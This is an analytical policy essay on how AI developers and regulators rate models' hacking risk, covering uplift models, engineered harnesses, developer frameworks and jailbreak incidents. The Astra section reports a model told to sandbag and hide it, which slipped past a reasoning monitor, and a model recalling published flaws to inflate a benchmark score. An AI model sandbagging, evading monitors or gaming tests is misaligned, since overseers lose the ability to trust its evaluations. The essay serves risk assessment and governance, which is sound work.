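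This objection is about uplift, so it can't be settled by measuring how well the system performs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way to work uplift out. They wrote for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and built models of nine kinds of attack, each with four factors:

expected harm per year = N × A × p × H

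N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm from each success. The uplift is the difference between the results of the calculation with and without AI.

Suppose five state teams each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 60% of the time. A model could change that in several ways:

| | Teams | Attempts per team | Chance of success | Successes per year |
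|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 5 | 10 | 60% | 30 |
| Model adds skill | 5 | 10 | 70% | 35 |
| Model adds scale | 5 | 50 | 60% | 150 |
| Model adds both | 5 | 50 | 70% | 175 |

If the model adds only skill, the teams gain five successes, or 17%, and the objection largely holds. If it also lets each team make five times as many attempts, they have almost six times as many successes, and the objection fails. A state with skilled hackers can still have too few of them, and a model that carries out most of each attack lets each hacker attack more targets.

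A chance of success cannot exceed 100%, so added skill could give teams that already succeed 60% of the time at most two-thirds more successes from the same number of attempts. The number of attempts has no such limit, although a state may run out of worthwhile targets or of people to act on what it steals.

#### Evidence for added scale

The Chinese campaign of 2025 gives a rough idea of how much more work a team can do with a model. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of extracting data from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Even if Claude took the shortest time and the person took the longest, one person could oversee six such jobs at once. In practice the number would be lower, because the attackers also had to check Claude's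 reports, some of which were false.

Artex seems to have had a similar effect. According to Constantin, US officials told the New York Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession.

Attackers who make more attempts may make each one less carefully. In the invented case, 250 attempts would still produce more successes than the original 50 unless the success rate fell from 60% to 12% or lower. The Chinese campaign targeted 30 organisations and succeeded against "a handful" of them. If that means four or five, the group succeeded about 15% of the time, though nobody knows how it would have done without Claude.

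Each success may also do less harm. Constantin quotes an interview in which Joe Lin, who runs a US company that develops offensive hacking tools, says attackers who use tools like Artex are "trading off on stealth" and on depth. If the faster successes each did a fifth as much harm, 175 of them would do as much harm as 35 of the old kind. The teams would then gain no more than if the model had improved only their skill.

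But working faster doesn't always make attackers easier to detect. The security company Bitdefender has described SilkParasite, a group probably linked to China that spies on governments in Central Asia. The group used seven families of remote-access malware, five of them previously unknown. It regularly changed its servers and encryption, and it installed extra functions on a victim's machine only when it needed them. Leftover test code and other traces suggest that the group used AI to help write the malware. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) sees this as a competent group doing more of the disciplined work it already did. Public exposure would once have set such a group back significantly, but now the group can replace its tools fairly quickly.

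SilkParasite is the best available answer to the objection, because it shows a skilled group apparently finding AI useful for careful work. But the evidence that the group used AI is indirect. *China’s ‘SilkParasite’ espionage operation targeting Central Asia with AI-assisted malware* (Greig, 2026) describes AI as helping at various points in development. The Chinese campaign came closer than this to a model running attacks inside an engineered system.

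#### Hard targets and better baselines

Added skill can greatly increase expected harm when a target is hard enough, even if the attacker makes no extra attempts. Suppose a state has a 2% chance of disabling a well-defended power grid, and a model in an engineered system raises it to 10%. The expected harm becomes five times as large. If the starting chance of success is p, added skill can multiply it by at most 1/p, which is about 1.7 when p is 60% and 50 when p is 2%. The objection is therefore weakest for the hardened targets that matter most to the Critical rating, unless a state's hackers can already break into those too.

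The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that SaferAI's baseline is an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. That baseline suits an estimate of how much harm AI causes overall. But a rating concerns one model, and by late 2026 a state team could choose among many other models.

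If the five teams can already make 50 attempts each with an open model and succeed in 60% of them, they have 150 successes before the new model arrives. The new model's uplift is then 25 successes, rather than the 145 it would be compared with no AI at all. The objection that the state needs no help from this model then returns, this time because the state already has a different one. Comparing the new model with the older one in the same harness would test this.

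Murray and colleagues' results give some support to the view that both skill and scale matter. In seven of their nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased estimated harm, and none of the four factors dominated across scenarios. The figures are tentative because nine security experts gave estimates for only one scenario, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the rest. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

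The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about the chance of success. This makes the objection hard to settle with a calculation, because the answer depends heavily on the number of attempts. Developers could get better figures by measuring how many simulated attacks one operator can supervise with and without the model, taking into account the time spent checking false results.

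### Criminals with a ready-made harness

The objection also suggests that less skilled attackers may gain more than states, because they have more to learn and fewer people to do the work. A public harness gives them engineering they could not have afforded.

In October 2026, a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-3358 began using Artex against financial companies, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). State groups were using the same tool. The developer took the code down that month, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

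Anthropic reports that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its examples include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

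Skill also predicted risk poorly among the accounts Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical sophistication and the rest of the attacker's risk score, so sophistication accounted for about 8% of the variation. They selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, and their score measures how worrying the use of AI was, so this doesn't establish that unskilled attackers do as much damage as skilled ones.

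Some claims about lone attackers go further than the evidence. Tenable argues that an individual in China built tooling comparable to what the Taiwan operator used. He ran Hermes with a DeepSeek model to scan for vulnerable systems automatically, but his confirmed data thefts came from attacks he carried out by hand. His harness saved him the work of finding targets, but he still supplied much of the skill needed to break in.

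Criminals can gain more successful attacks than states and still add less harm. Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time, for 20 successes. A ready-made harness and a new model raise this to 25 attempts per group and a 10% success rate, for 500 successes. That is 25 times as many, while the state teams' successes increase less than sixfold. The criminals have 480 extra successes and the states 145. But if a state's success does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a criminal's, the states account for more of the added harm.

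Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help either low-level or high-level attackers more, so a developer can't assume that a threat model built around states will cover everyone else, or the reverse. The two groups may also need different safeguards. Refusals and account monitoring can stop many criminals who depend on a hosted model, but a state might steal the weights and avoid both.

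Engineered performance is also less closely tied to state attackers if criminals can gain a lot from it. If anyone can download a harness that raises a model's performance, the rating should count that performance even if the threat model excludes states. Whether to include states matters only for further performance that requires private engineering. At OpenAI's High level, where the main concern is the volume of attacks, widely used public harnesses may account for most of the risk. At the Critical level, one successful attack could be catastrophic, so a developer has much stronger reason to assume a state attacker with its own harness.

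## What developers' frameworks and public rules require

OpenAI's rules lean towards counting what an attacker's engineers could add to a model, but they do not clearly require the company to build and test an engineered system. The attackers assumed in other developers' thresholds range from a low-skilled hacker to a well-funded team of experts, and several thresholds specify no attacker. In 2026, OpenAI and a smaller developer, Reflection, based their ratings largely on tests in general-purpose harnesses, and both acknowledged that a better harness could improve the model's performance.

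### What OpenAI's tests are supposed to measure

Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, tests should approximate everything that the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model. OpenAI lists three ways of doing this: running the model at its most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and putting it in the "best presently-available scaffolds". Testers should also match the access that attackers will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, testers should fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

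OpenAI wants to know what an attacker could extract from a model, and engineering is one way to extract it. This goal conflicts with the view that a rating should exclude whatever engineers contribute.

But the goal and the method can lead to different answers. Suppose a model stays below Critical in every existing harness, and a state could build a better one in six months. The goal covers the better harness if the threat model includes the state, but the method doesn't clearly cover it, because a harness that nobody has built is hard to describe as "presently available". The phrase is ambiguous even for existing harnesses. AISLE and XBOW have working systems, but OpenAI would probably need their cooperation to test a model in one. If the phrase covers only what OpenAI could use today, it leaves out most of the systems in dispute.

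OpenAI partly makes up for this by treating any one-time result as a lower bound and promising to take the uncertainty into account. But its framework gives no figure for how far the true capability might exceed the measured one. A developer could arguably comply either by choosing the higher rating or by mentioning the uncertainty and keeping the lower one.

OpenAI deals more concretely with two other causes of low scores. If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms in a test, OpenAI's policy in the framework is for testers to find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or to use a conservative upper bound. Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% in a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which put it above the experts' score of 80%. OpenAI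 has no similar adjustment for a missing harness. One would be harder to design, because testers can't count the successes that a harness nobody has built would have produced.

The framework's hacking thresholds also leave the attacker unspecified. They describe only abilities and targets, whereas the biological thresholds specify a novice at High and an expert as one route to Critical. The amount of elicitation for hacking therefore depends on a separate threat model, which an internal group of OpenAI leaders approves. OpenAI was more specific when it released Astra, with a misuse threat model that covered both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. Its scenarios included a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

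OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model", and its framework also applies to whole agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier of capability. If OpenAI built such a system around an older model, even for internal use only, the system would need its own assessment. The same system built by outsiders would not be an OpenAI deployment and would matter only as evidence of what the model can do.

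OpenAI also addresses the objection that a state could use another company's model. It considers rival models when deciding whether its safeguards are good enough, but not when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

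### How OpenAI rated Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. But the September announcement still linked to the 2025 version, so OpenAI rated its first Critical model under rules it had already decided to replace.

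The 2025 threshold requires that a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit zero-days, while the 2026 announcements refer to "the model". This change in wording probably matters little, because Astra had tools in the tests and OpenAI's evidence did not depend on how broadly anyone reads "the right tools and access".

#### The expert-led tests

The evidence closest to the threshold came from long tests on real software. OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the kernel (the core) of an operating system. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the task. It received each target's source code, working copies of the software, and common research tools such as debuggers.

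Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit, which took another 12 hours. Astra took less than 12 hours to write an operating system exploit that gave an ordinary user full control.

The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. OpenAI notes that people usually play a larger role in such work, by pointing the agent to a part of the software they know and stopping it from following dead ends. This restriction suits a threshold that requires success without human intervention, but it also means the tests probably understate what a skilled attacker could achieve by working alongside Astra.

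Astra therefore reached Critical without a specialist hacking harness, although 64 subagents working for many hours can use far more computing than most plain tests allow. The case supports counting results achieved with general-purpose tools and large budgets toward a rating. It does not settle whether success in an engineered system alone would justify a Critical rating, because OpenAI did not have to decide that.

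#### How much judgement the rating needed

The threshold requires working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular also reported successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, some of them serious. In its tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's finding that Astra never beat a fully hardened target seems to conflict with OpenAI's own results. The two companies may have used "hardened" differently.

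OpenAI therefore had to judge whether the successes were broad enough, which the framework allows it to do. The Critical rating seems reasonable because Astra attacked two well-protected kinds of software with little specialist preparation, and a determined attacker could do more. OpenAI does not explain how much weight, if any, it gave to what a better harness might add.

The system card describes all of its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out behaviour that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers saw. Astra may also be able to hide what it can do. OpenAI told it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was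 following instructions, so the test does not show that it held back in the hacking evaluations.

A score can also overstate the ability that matters, in which case it is not a lower bound. OpenAI suspects that this happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, already published flaw and used that instead. Recalling published flaws is useful to an attacker, but it is poor evidence that the model can exploit a flaw nobody has written about. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is better evidence, because all but one of its flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

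### Which attackers other developers assume

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report collects its members' hacking thresholds as of that January. The table shortens them. Its last column, which concerns a harness that a state has built and kept private, is an inference from the thresholds' wording.

| Developer | Attacker named | What crosses the threshold | Would performance in a state's private harness count? |
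|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | None | Zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel attacks on hardened targets, without human direction | Probably, if nobody steps in during the attack |
| Microsoft (Critical) | A low-skilled attacker, or a well-resourced expert one | Meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws for the first, or novel and effective strategies against hardened targets for the second | Yes, for the expert attacker |
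| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge | Help beyond public tools in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | No, unless such an attacker could obtain the harness |
| Meta | None | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, or automated, reliable exploitation of critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Probably, because the threshold describes an outcome |
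| Google DeepMind | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Only if the model adds enough to what the state could already do |
| Anthropic | None | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Unclear |

Microsoft comes closest to settling the dispute, because it names an attacker who has the resources for an engineered system. Its framework is therefore at least one exception to the Forum's observation that frameworks generally leave out such attackers. But Microsoft does not specify how long the expert attacker has to prepare, or whether testers must do the same preparation.

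Under Amazon's wording, by contrast, only public harnesses would count, because a person with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking is unlikely to spend months building a harness but could download one. A model could therefore cross Amazon's threshold on the day someone published a harness, even though the model's weights had not changed and a state might already have been using the same harness for a year.

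Google DeepMind's threshold depends on uplift, so the objection that a state may need little help applies to it directly. Meta's two thresholds in the table depend on outcomes, so if an automated attack compromises the network, it matters little whether the model or the engineers deserve the credit. Meta would still have to decide how much effort to put into testing whether its model could produce that outcome.

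Anthropic has revised its policy considerably since the Forum collected these thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions defined capability levels and the protections each required, and that the company committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic released a substantially rewritten version in February 2026 and three more revisions by the end of May. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with procedures for external review of those reports. Notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix. How Anthropic treats harnesses may therefore depend more on what it argues in each Risk Report than on the wording of a threshold.

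The Forum sets no common standard for elicitation. It describes hacking exercises in which developers fine-tune models or give them tools and scaffolding to test the "upper bound" of potential harm, whereas OpenAI calls its results a lower bound. These descriptions are compatible if the Forum is referring to what testers aim to find and OpenAI to what testers can prove. Anyone who treats the measured score as the upper bound will underestimate the risk.

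### What public rules add

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements, including those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU AI Act. The framework therefore shows how one developer interprets these rules.

It uses a lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The risk counts if the model's contribution is material, even if engineers did most of the work on the attack system. A tiny model that adds almost nothing to its harness, like the one in Riegler and colleagues' experiment, would not be contributing materially.

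OpenAI divides hacking risk into three tiers here. The second closely follows the High threshold but also names a type of attacker, requiring that the model give substantial help to "small organizations". A small organisation could run a public harness and perhaps pay for some automated tuning, but it could not match the hundred specialists in a leading state operation. The third tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word and names no attacker.

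The framework also adds safety margins to the lower-bound rule. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. The same reasoning could apply to a model that falls just short of a threshold in a general-purpose harness, because a specialist harness might well make up the difference. OpenAI does not specify how close the score has to be.

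OpenAI adds that some evaluations can help rule out a new level of capability. That is hard to reconcile with treating every result as a lower bound, unless the evaluation is much easier than the threshold. If a model can't exploit simple flaws even with plenty of help, a better harness is unlikely to let it break into hardened systems, but if it narrowly fails a realistic attack, a better harness could easily change the result. A low score can rule out that a model has reached a threshold only when the gap between its performance and the threshold is larger than any plausible gain from engineering, and nobody has measured that gain well.

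The EU Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, addresses elicitation more directly. It calls for developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic misusers could achieve. When the risk scenario includes a state attacker, this comes closer to requiring an engineered system than OpenAI's "presently-available" wording does, because the standard depends on the attacker's ability rather than on existing tools. A developer could still argue that a six-month engineering project is not realistic for the attackers in its scenario.

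### When a better harness appears after release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". XBOW published its results with GPT-5 shortly after OpenAI had rated the model below High, and results like these should prompt a reassessment. But OpenAI sets no deadline for reassessing and does not specify how large an improvement must be to trigger a reassessment.

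The framework applies again when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys a model, for example by letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features. These examples are all OpenAI's own decisions. They don't include a harness published by someone else, which could increase the danger just as much.

An early underestimate can also carry over to other models. When OpenAI makes a smaller or further-trained version of a model it rated below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable. If the original model would have been rated High with a better harness, versions made from it may have the same undetected ability and also be rated too low.

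The Frontier Model Forum says developers often run hacking evaluations before adding safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. Attackers can begin adapting their harnesses to the finished model only after release. The Forum advises companies to keep updating their threat models with new intelligence and incident reports, but this doesn't replace retesting the model.

Under a more useful provision of the governance framework, OpenAI records why it accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A public harness that greatly improves a model's hacking is clearly foreseeable. If OpenAI named this condition in advance, its staff would know when to reopen the decision. The published framework does not show whether OpenAI has done so for any model.

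### Beam and its untuned harness

Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, in 2026 and rated its hacking risk Limited. Since the company can't recall the weights, that rating has to remain accurate when people run the model in later harnesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually direct about the weakness of its evidence and describes the score as "a property of the harness as much as of the model".

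Reflection tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. Forty tested individual skills, and ten required a long, multi-stage attack. Beam worked alone on a machine with standard security tools and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It ran in the public version of Mirror, Reflection's own harness, which nobody had tuned for hacking. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones and a few of the 14 hard ones, but not the single expert challenge.

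The company concedes that a stronger harness would probably raise these scores, perhaps materially. It keeps the Limited rating because success fell steeply between the medium and hard challenges, and because Beam was still far from able to carry out a difficult intrusion alone. Beam left most of the long challenges unsolved, but the company thinks the harness is unlikely to be the cause because those tasks are so long and complex.

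That last argument is weak. A good harness can help most on long tasks, so their length doesn't rule out the harness as a cause of the failures. The steep fall in success is better evidence, but it was measured with the same untuned harness. Reflection could have checked by rerunning the failed challenges in a harness built for hacking.

Beam's rating is also based on a comparison with other models, which depends less on the harness. Reflection defines Limited partly as no material expansion of the threat beyond comparable open-weight models. In the test, Beam did better than the other Western open models and worse than the leading open ones. A better harness would probably raise the other models' scores too, so Beam might stay in about the same place. The ranking could still change, because some models gain much more from a harness than others. Starace found this on tasks other than hacking.

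A comparative standard can also miss a danger that all the models share. Suppose a new public harness made every leading open model able to break into ordinary corporate networks. Each model would still look similar to its competitors, and each developer could rate its own model Limited. Reflection's definition partly addresses this, because a Limited model must also cause no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders. But Reflection counts only a shift due to the model itself, and a developer could attribute this one to the harness.

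The written rules are therefore stricter than this practice. OpenAI's framework would call for the best available scaffolds and, for a model with public weights, fine-tuning as well. Reflection is not bound by that framework, and its own evaluation used a general-purpose harness. OpenAI also used a general-purpose harness for its main tests of Astra. A better harness could have changed the result for a model rated Limited, but it could only have strengthened the case for Astra's rating, which was already the highest.

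## Ways to record engineering effort in a rating

A developer can choose from at least five rating designs that fall between ignoring engineered systems and counting them in full. Each depends on an assumption that test results alone can't supply.

In an invented example, a model completes a simulated attack in 20% of single attempts in a plain test, 45% with a harness that a team built in a week, and 80% with a system that specialists built over six months. The higher rating starts at 50%. The model gets the lower rating if the developer ignores engineering and the higher one if the six-month system counts in full.

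| Design | Rating for the invented model | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin added to the plain-test result | Higher if the margin is at least 30 points | How much engineering would add |
| Separate ratings for different attackers | Lower for attackers with a week to spend, higher for those with six months | Which attacker's rating sets the safeguards |
| Model figure and system figure side by side | None until someone chooses between 20% and 80% | Which figure counts |
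| Reopening the rating when a better harness appears | Lower at first, higher after a retest in the six-month system | Whether the developer learns of the system in time |
| Rating the system, with a duty on its builder | Lower for the model, higher for the system | Whether the system's rating carries back to the model |

### A safety margin on the plain-test result

The simplest design adds an allowance for engineering that the developer has not tested:

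adjusted score = plain-test score + margin

The developer has to estimate the margin from other models and tasks. Wei and colleagues' low-effort improvements added about 23 percentage points on easy puzzles, a relative gain of 40%. The same gain in points would raise the invented model's score to 43%, and the same relative gain would raise it to 28%. Neither is enough for the higher rating. A developer who knew that six months of work would add 60 points would choose a larger margin, but would already know roughly how well the engineered system would perform and so have little need for a margin.

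The result also depends on the quality of the plain test. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, advised testers to use the best available scaffolding, with at least a command line, step-by-step reasoning and a way to manage long tasks. A developer that followed this advice might start from the week's harness, at 45%, and would then need a margin of only 5 points.

A fixed margin therefore rewards poor testing. With a margin of 20 points, a developer that stopped at the plain test would report 40% and keep the lower rating, while one that spent a week on the harness would report 65%. A regulator could reduce this incentive by specifying a minimum harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) takes a step in that direction by asking outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of the company's models in Codex.

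The margin should probably be larger when scores are still rising at the end of testing. In an AISI test that OpenAI cites, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and more tokens might have improved it further. Performance-cost curves like those Wei recommends would help a developer judge how large to make the margin.

Raters can also add a margin to a cost estimate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. In one test, a model succeeded 1.7% of the time, but each attempt cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average. Irregular would add a margin to such estimates because attackers may have better agents than the testers. Cost per success suits attackers who can keep trying without alerting the defenders. If the invented model's attempts are independent, four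 attempts without extra engineering give it a 59% chance of at least one success.

Raising a model's rating by a margin, to allow for better systems that might be built around it, adds little to the cost of testing. Users bear most of the burden, because a generous margin imposes safeguards on some models that don't need them. The margin partly satisfies people who worry about state attackers. People who credit engineers for a system's performance can reasonably object that the model's rating would rise because of systems that may never exist.

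### Separate ratings for different attackers

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that one model can pose very different risks depending on whether a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state programme uses it. A developer could rate the model separately for each type of attacker, using as much engineering in the test as that attacker could carry out.

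Suppose the developer rates the hypothetical model separately for an individual with plain tools, a criminal group that spends a week on a harness, and a state that spends six months on one. The model gets the higher rating only for the state. If the highest rating sets all the safeguards, they are the same as if the six-month system counted in full. If each rating sets its own safeguards, the developer might protect the model's weights from theft but leave ordinary access unchanged. That would be a mistake if state hackers could open accounts, as they did in the 2025 campaign that used Claude Code.

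This design takes a lot of work because someone has to build or estimate the six-month system. OpenAI considers it ideal to build a custom harness for each task and model to bring out the model's full ability, but currently impractical. A developer could also game the design by assuming that a state would spend only a few weeks on engineering, or by publicising the lowest rating. Still, the design does more to satisfy both sides than a margin does, because readers can see how much engineering each rating assumes.

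### How security certification scores effort

Security certification already uses a similar approach. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, evaluators work out how capable an attacker a product can resist. The Swedish certification body FMV lists five categories of attack potential, from Basic to Beyond High. Evaluators add up points for what an attack requires, including time, expertise, equipment, and knowledge of the product and access to it, so a high total means the attack takes a lot of effort.

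The rules for smartcards are especially relevant because they score the work of creating an attack separately from the work of repeating it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, assigns these points for time:

| Time needed | Creating the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
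| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months (in exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |

Evaluators add the two time scores to the points for the other factors. In the bands published by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, a total of 16 to 20 points means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, and 31 or more means it resists those with High potential.

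A developer could score the engineering needed to lift a model over a threshold in the same way. Six months spent building a harness would score 6 points, only twice as many as eight days. If an attacker then needed three weeks to adapt the harness to each target, that would add another 6. Weighting adaptation time more heavily suits harnesses, because attackers must repeat that work for each new target.

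The smartcard rules also account for the spread of attack techniques. Evaluators assume that the first attacker gives everyone else complete instructions, although ENISA concedes that rival criminals might not share them. After a date the certification body chooses, the time and expertise spent developing a new type of attack no longer earn points. By the same logic, the six points for building a harness would no longer count once the harness was widely available.

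Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, so they may have to estimate how long the full attack would take. To award the points for an attack that takes more than four months, they must justify the estimate with measurements or analysis. The developer can challenge the estimate, and if the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

AI evaluators could use this procedure, but their estimates would be less reliable. Someone who has recovered part of a secret key can often calculate how long the rest will take, whereas testers who have worked on a harness for a month have no comparable way to predict what five more months would add.

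### A model figure beside a system figure

Riegler and colleagues want evaluators to report the model's contribution separately from the system's performance, and to state which one they are crediting. The developer of the hypothetical model would publish both figures, 20% and 80%, and describe the harness used for each.

OpenAI recommends a similar separation, based on the claim a test is meant to support. To find out how much a system can do, testers should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses. In both cases, OpenAI wants reports to state the harness, budget and cost.

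The two published figures, 20% and 80%, still aren't enough to determine a rating, because they leave out how well an older model would do in the same system. If an older, widely available model scores 75% there, the new model adds only 5 points. If the older model scores 30%, the system passes the threshold only because of the new model.

The evaluator pays for the extra tests and can influence what they appear to show. If the plain harness is very weak, almost all of the system's performance will seem to come from the engineers' work. A system figure can also be too high if the model cheats. OpenAI cites a METR evaluation in which GPT-5.4 appeared able to handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers stopped counting successes that exploited shortcuts in the tests. Riegler and colleagues recommend letting outsiders audit the evaluation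 code.

This design gives people who credit the engineers the separation they want, and it gives people worried about state attackers a measurement of the full system. It does not resolve the disagreement about the rating itself.

### A restriction based on one way of using a model

In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers reported getting past the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners.

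The government's directive arrived on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 that evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

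The two sides disagreed about what the researchers had found. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a much more serious finding, that Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, says the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

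Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave more detail about Amazon's report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

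If those tests are right, the reported technique gave attackers little they couldn't already get, so it was a weak reason to restrict the model. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and its tests do not rule out the broader workaround that Fox Business describes.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It worked in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, which CyberScoop expected to make defensive work with Fable 5 harder. Willison (2026) quotes a critic who argues that the prompts were ordinary defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs.

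The case only partly resembles the dispute about engineered systems. A jailbreak gets past safeguards, whereas a harness helps a model perform better, and the prompts Anthropic described took little engineering. But the finding concerned a combination of model, prompt and task, while the restriction applied to every use of the model. The restriction also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Riegler and colleagues argue that the two sides had no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what other public models could do.

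### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that tries to provide such a measure. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on.
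- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill in using AI it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain scores zero overall. Riegler and colleagues explain that the gain is zero when a publicly available tool can achieve an equivalent result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no additional expert input.

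The phrase "equivalent harness" prevents a misleading comparison. Suppose the invented model scores 80% in the six-month system and an older public model scores 78% there, so the new model's gain is small. If an assessor compared the new model's 80% with the older model's score in a plain harness, most of the apparent gain would come from the engineers' work. The condition about expert input prevents the opposite mistake, which is understating the gain. If the older model reaches 78% only after specialists retune the harness, attackers without such help may still gain a great deal from the new model.

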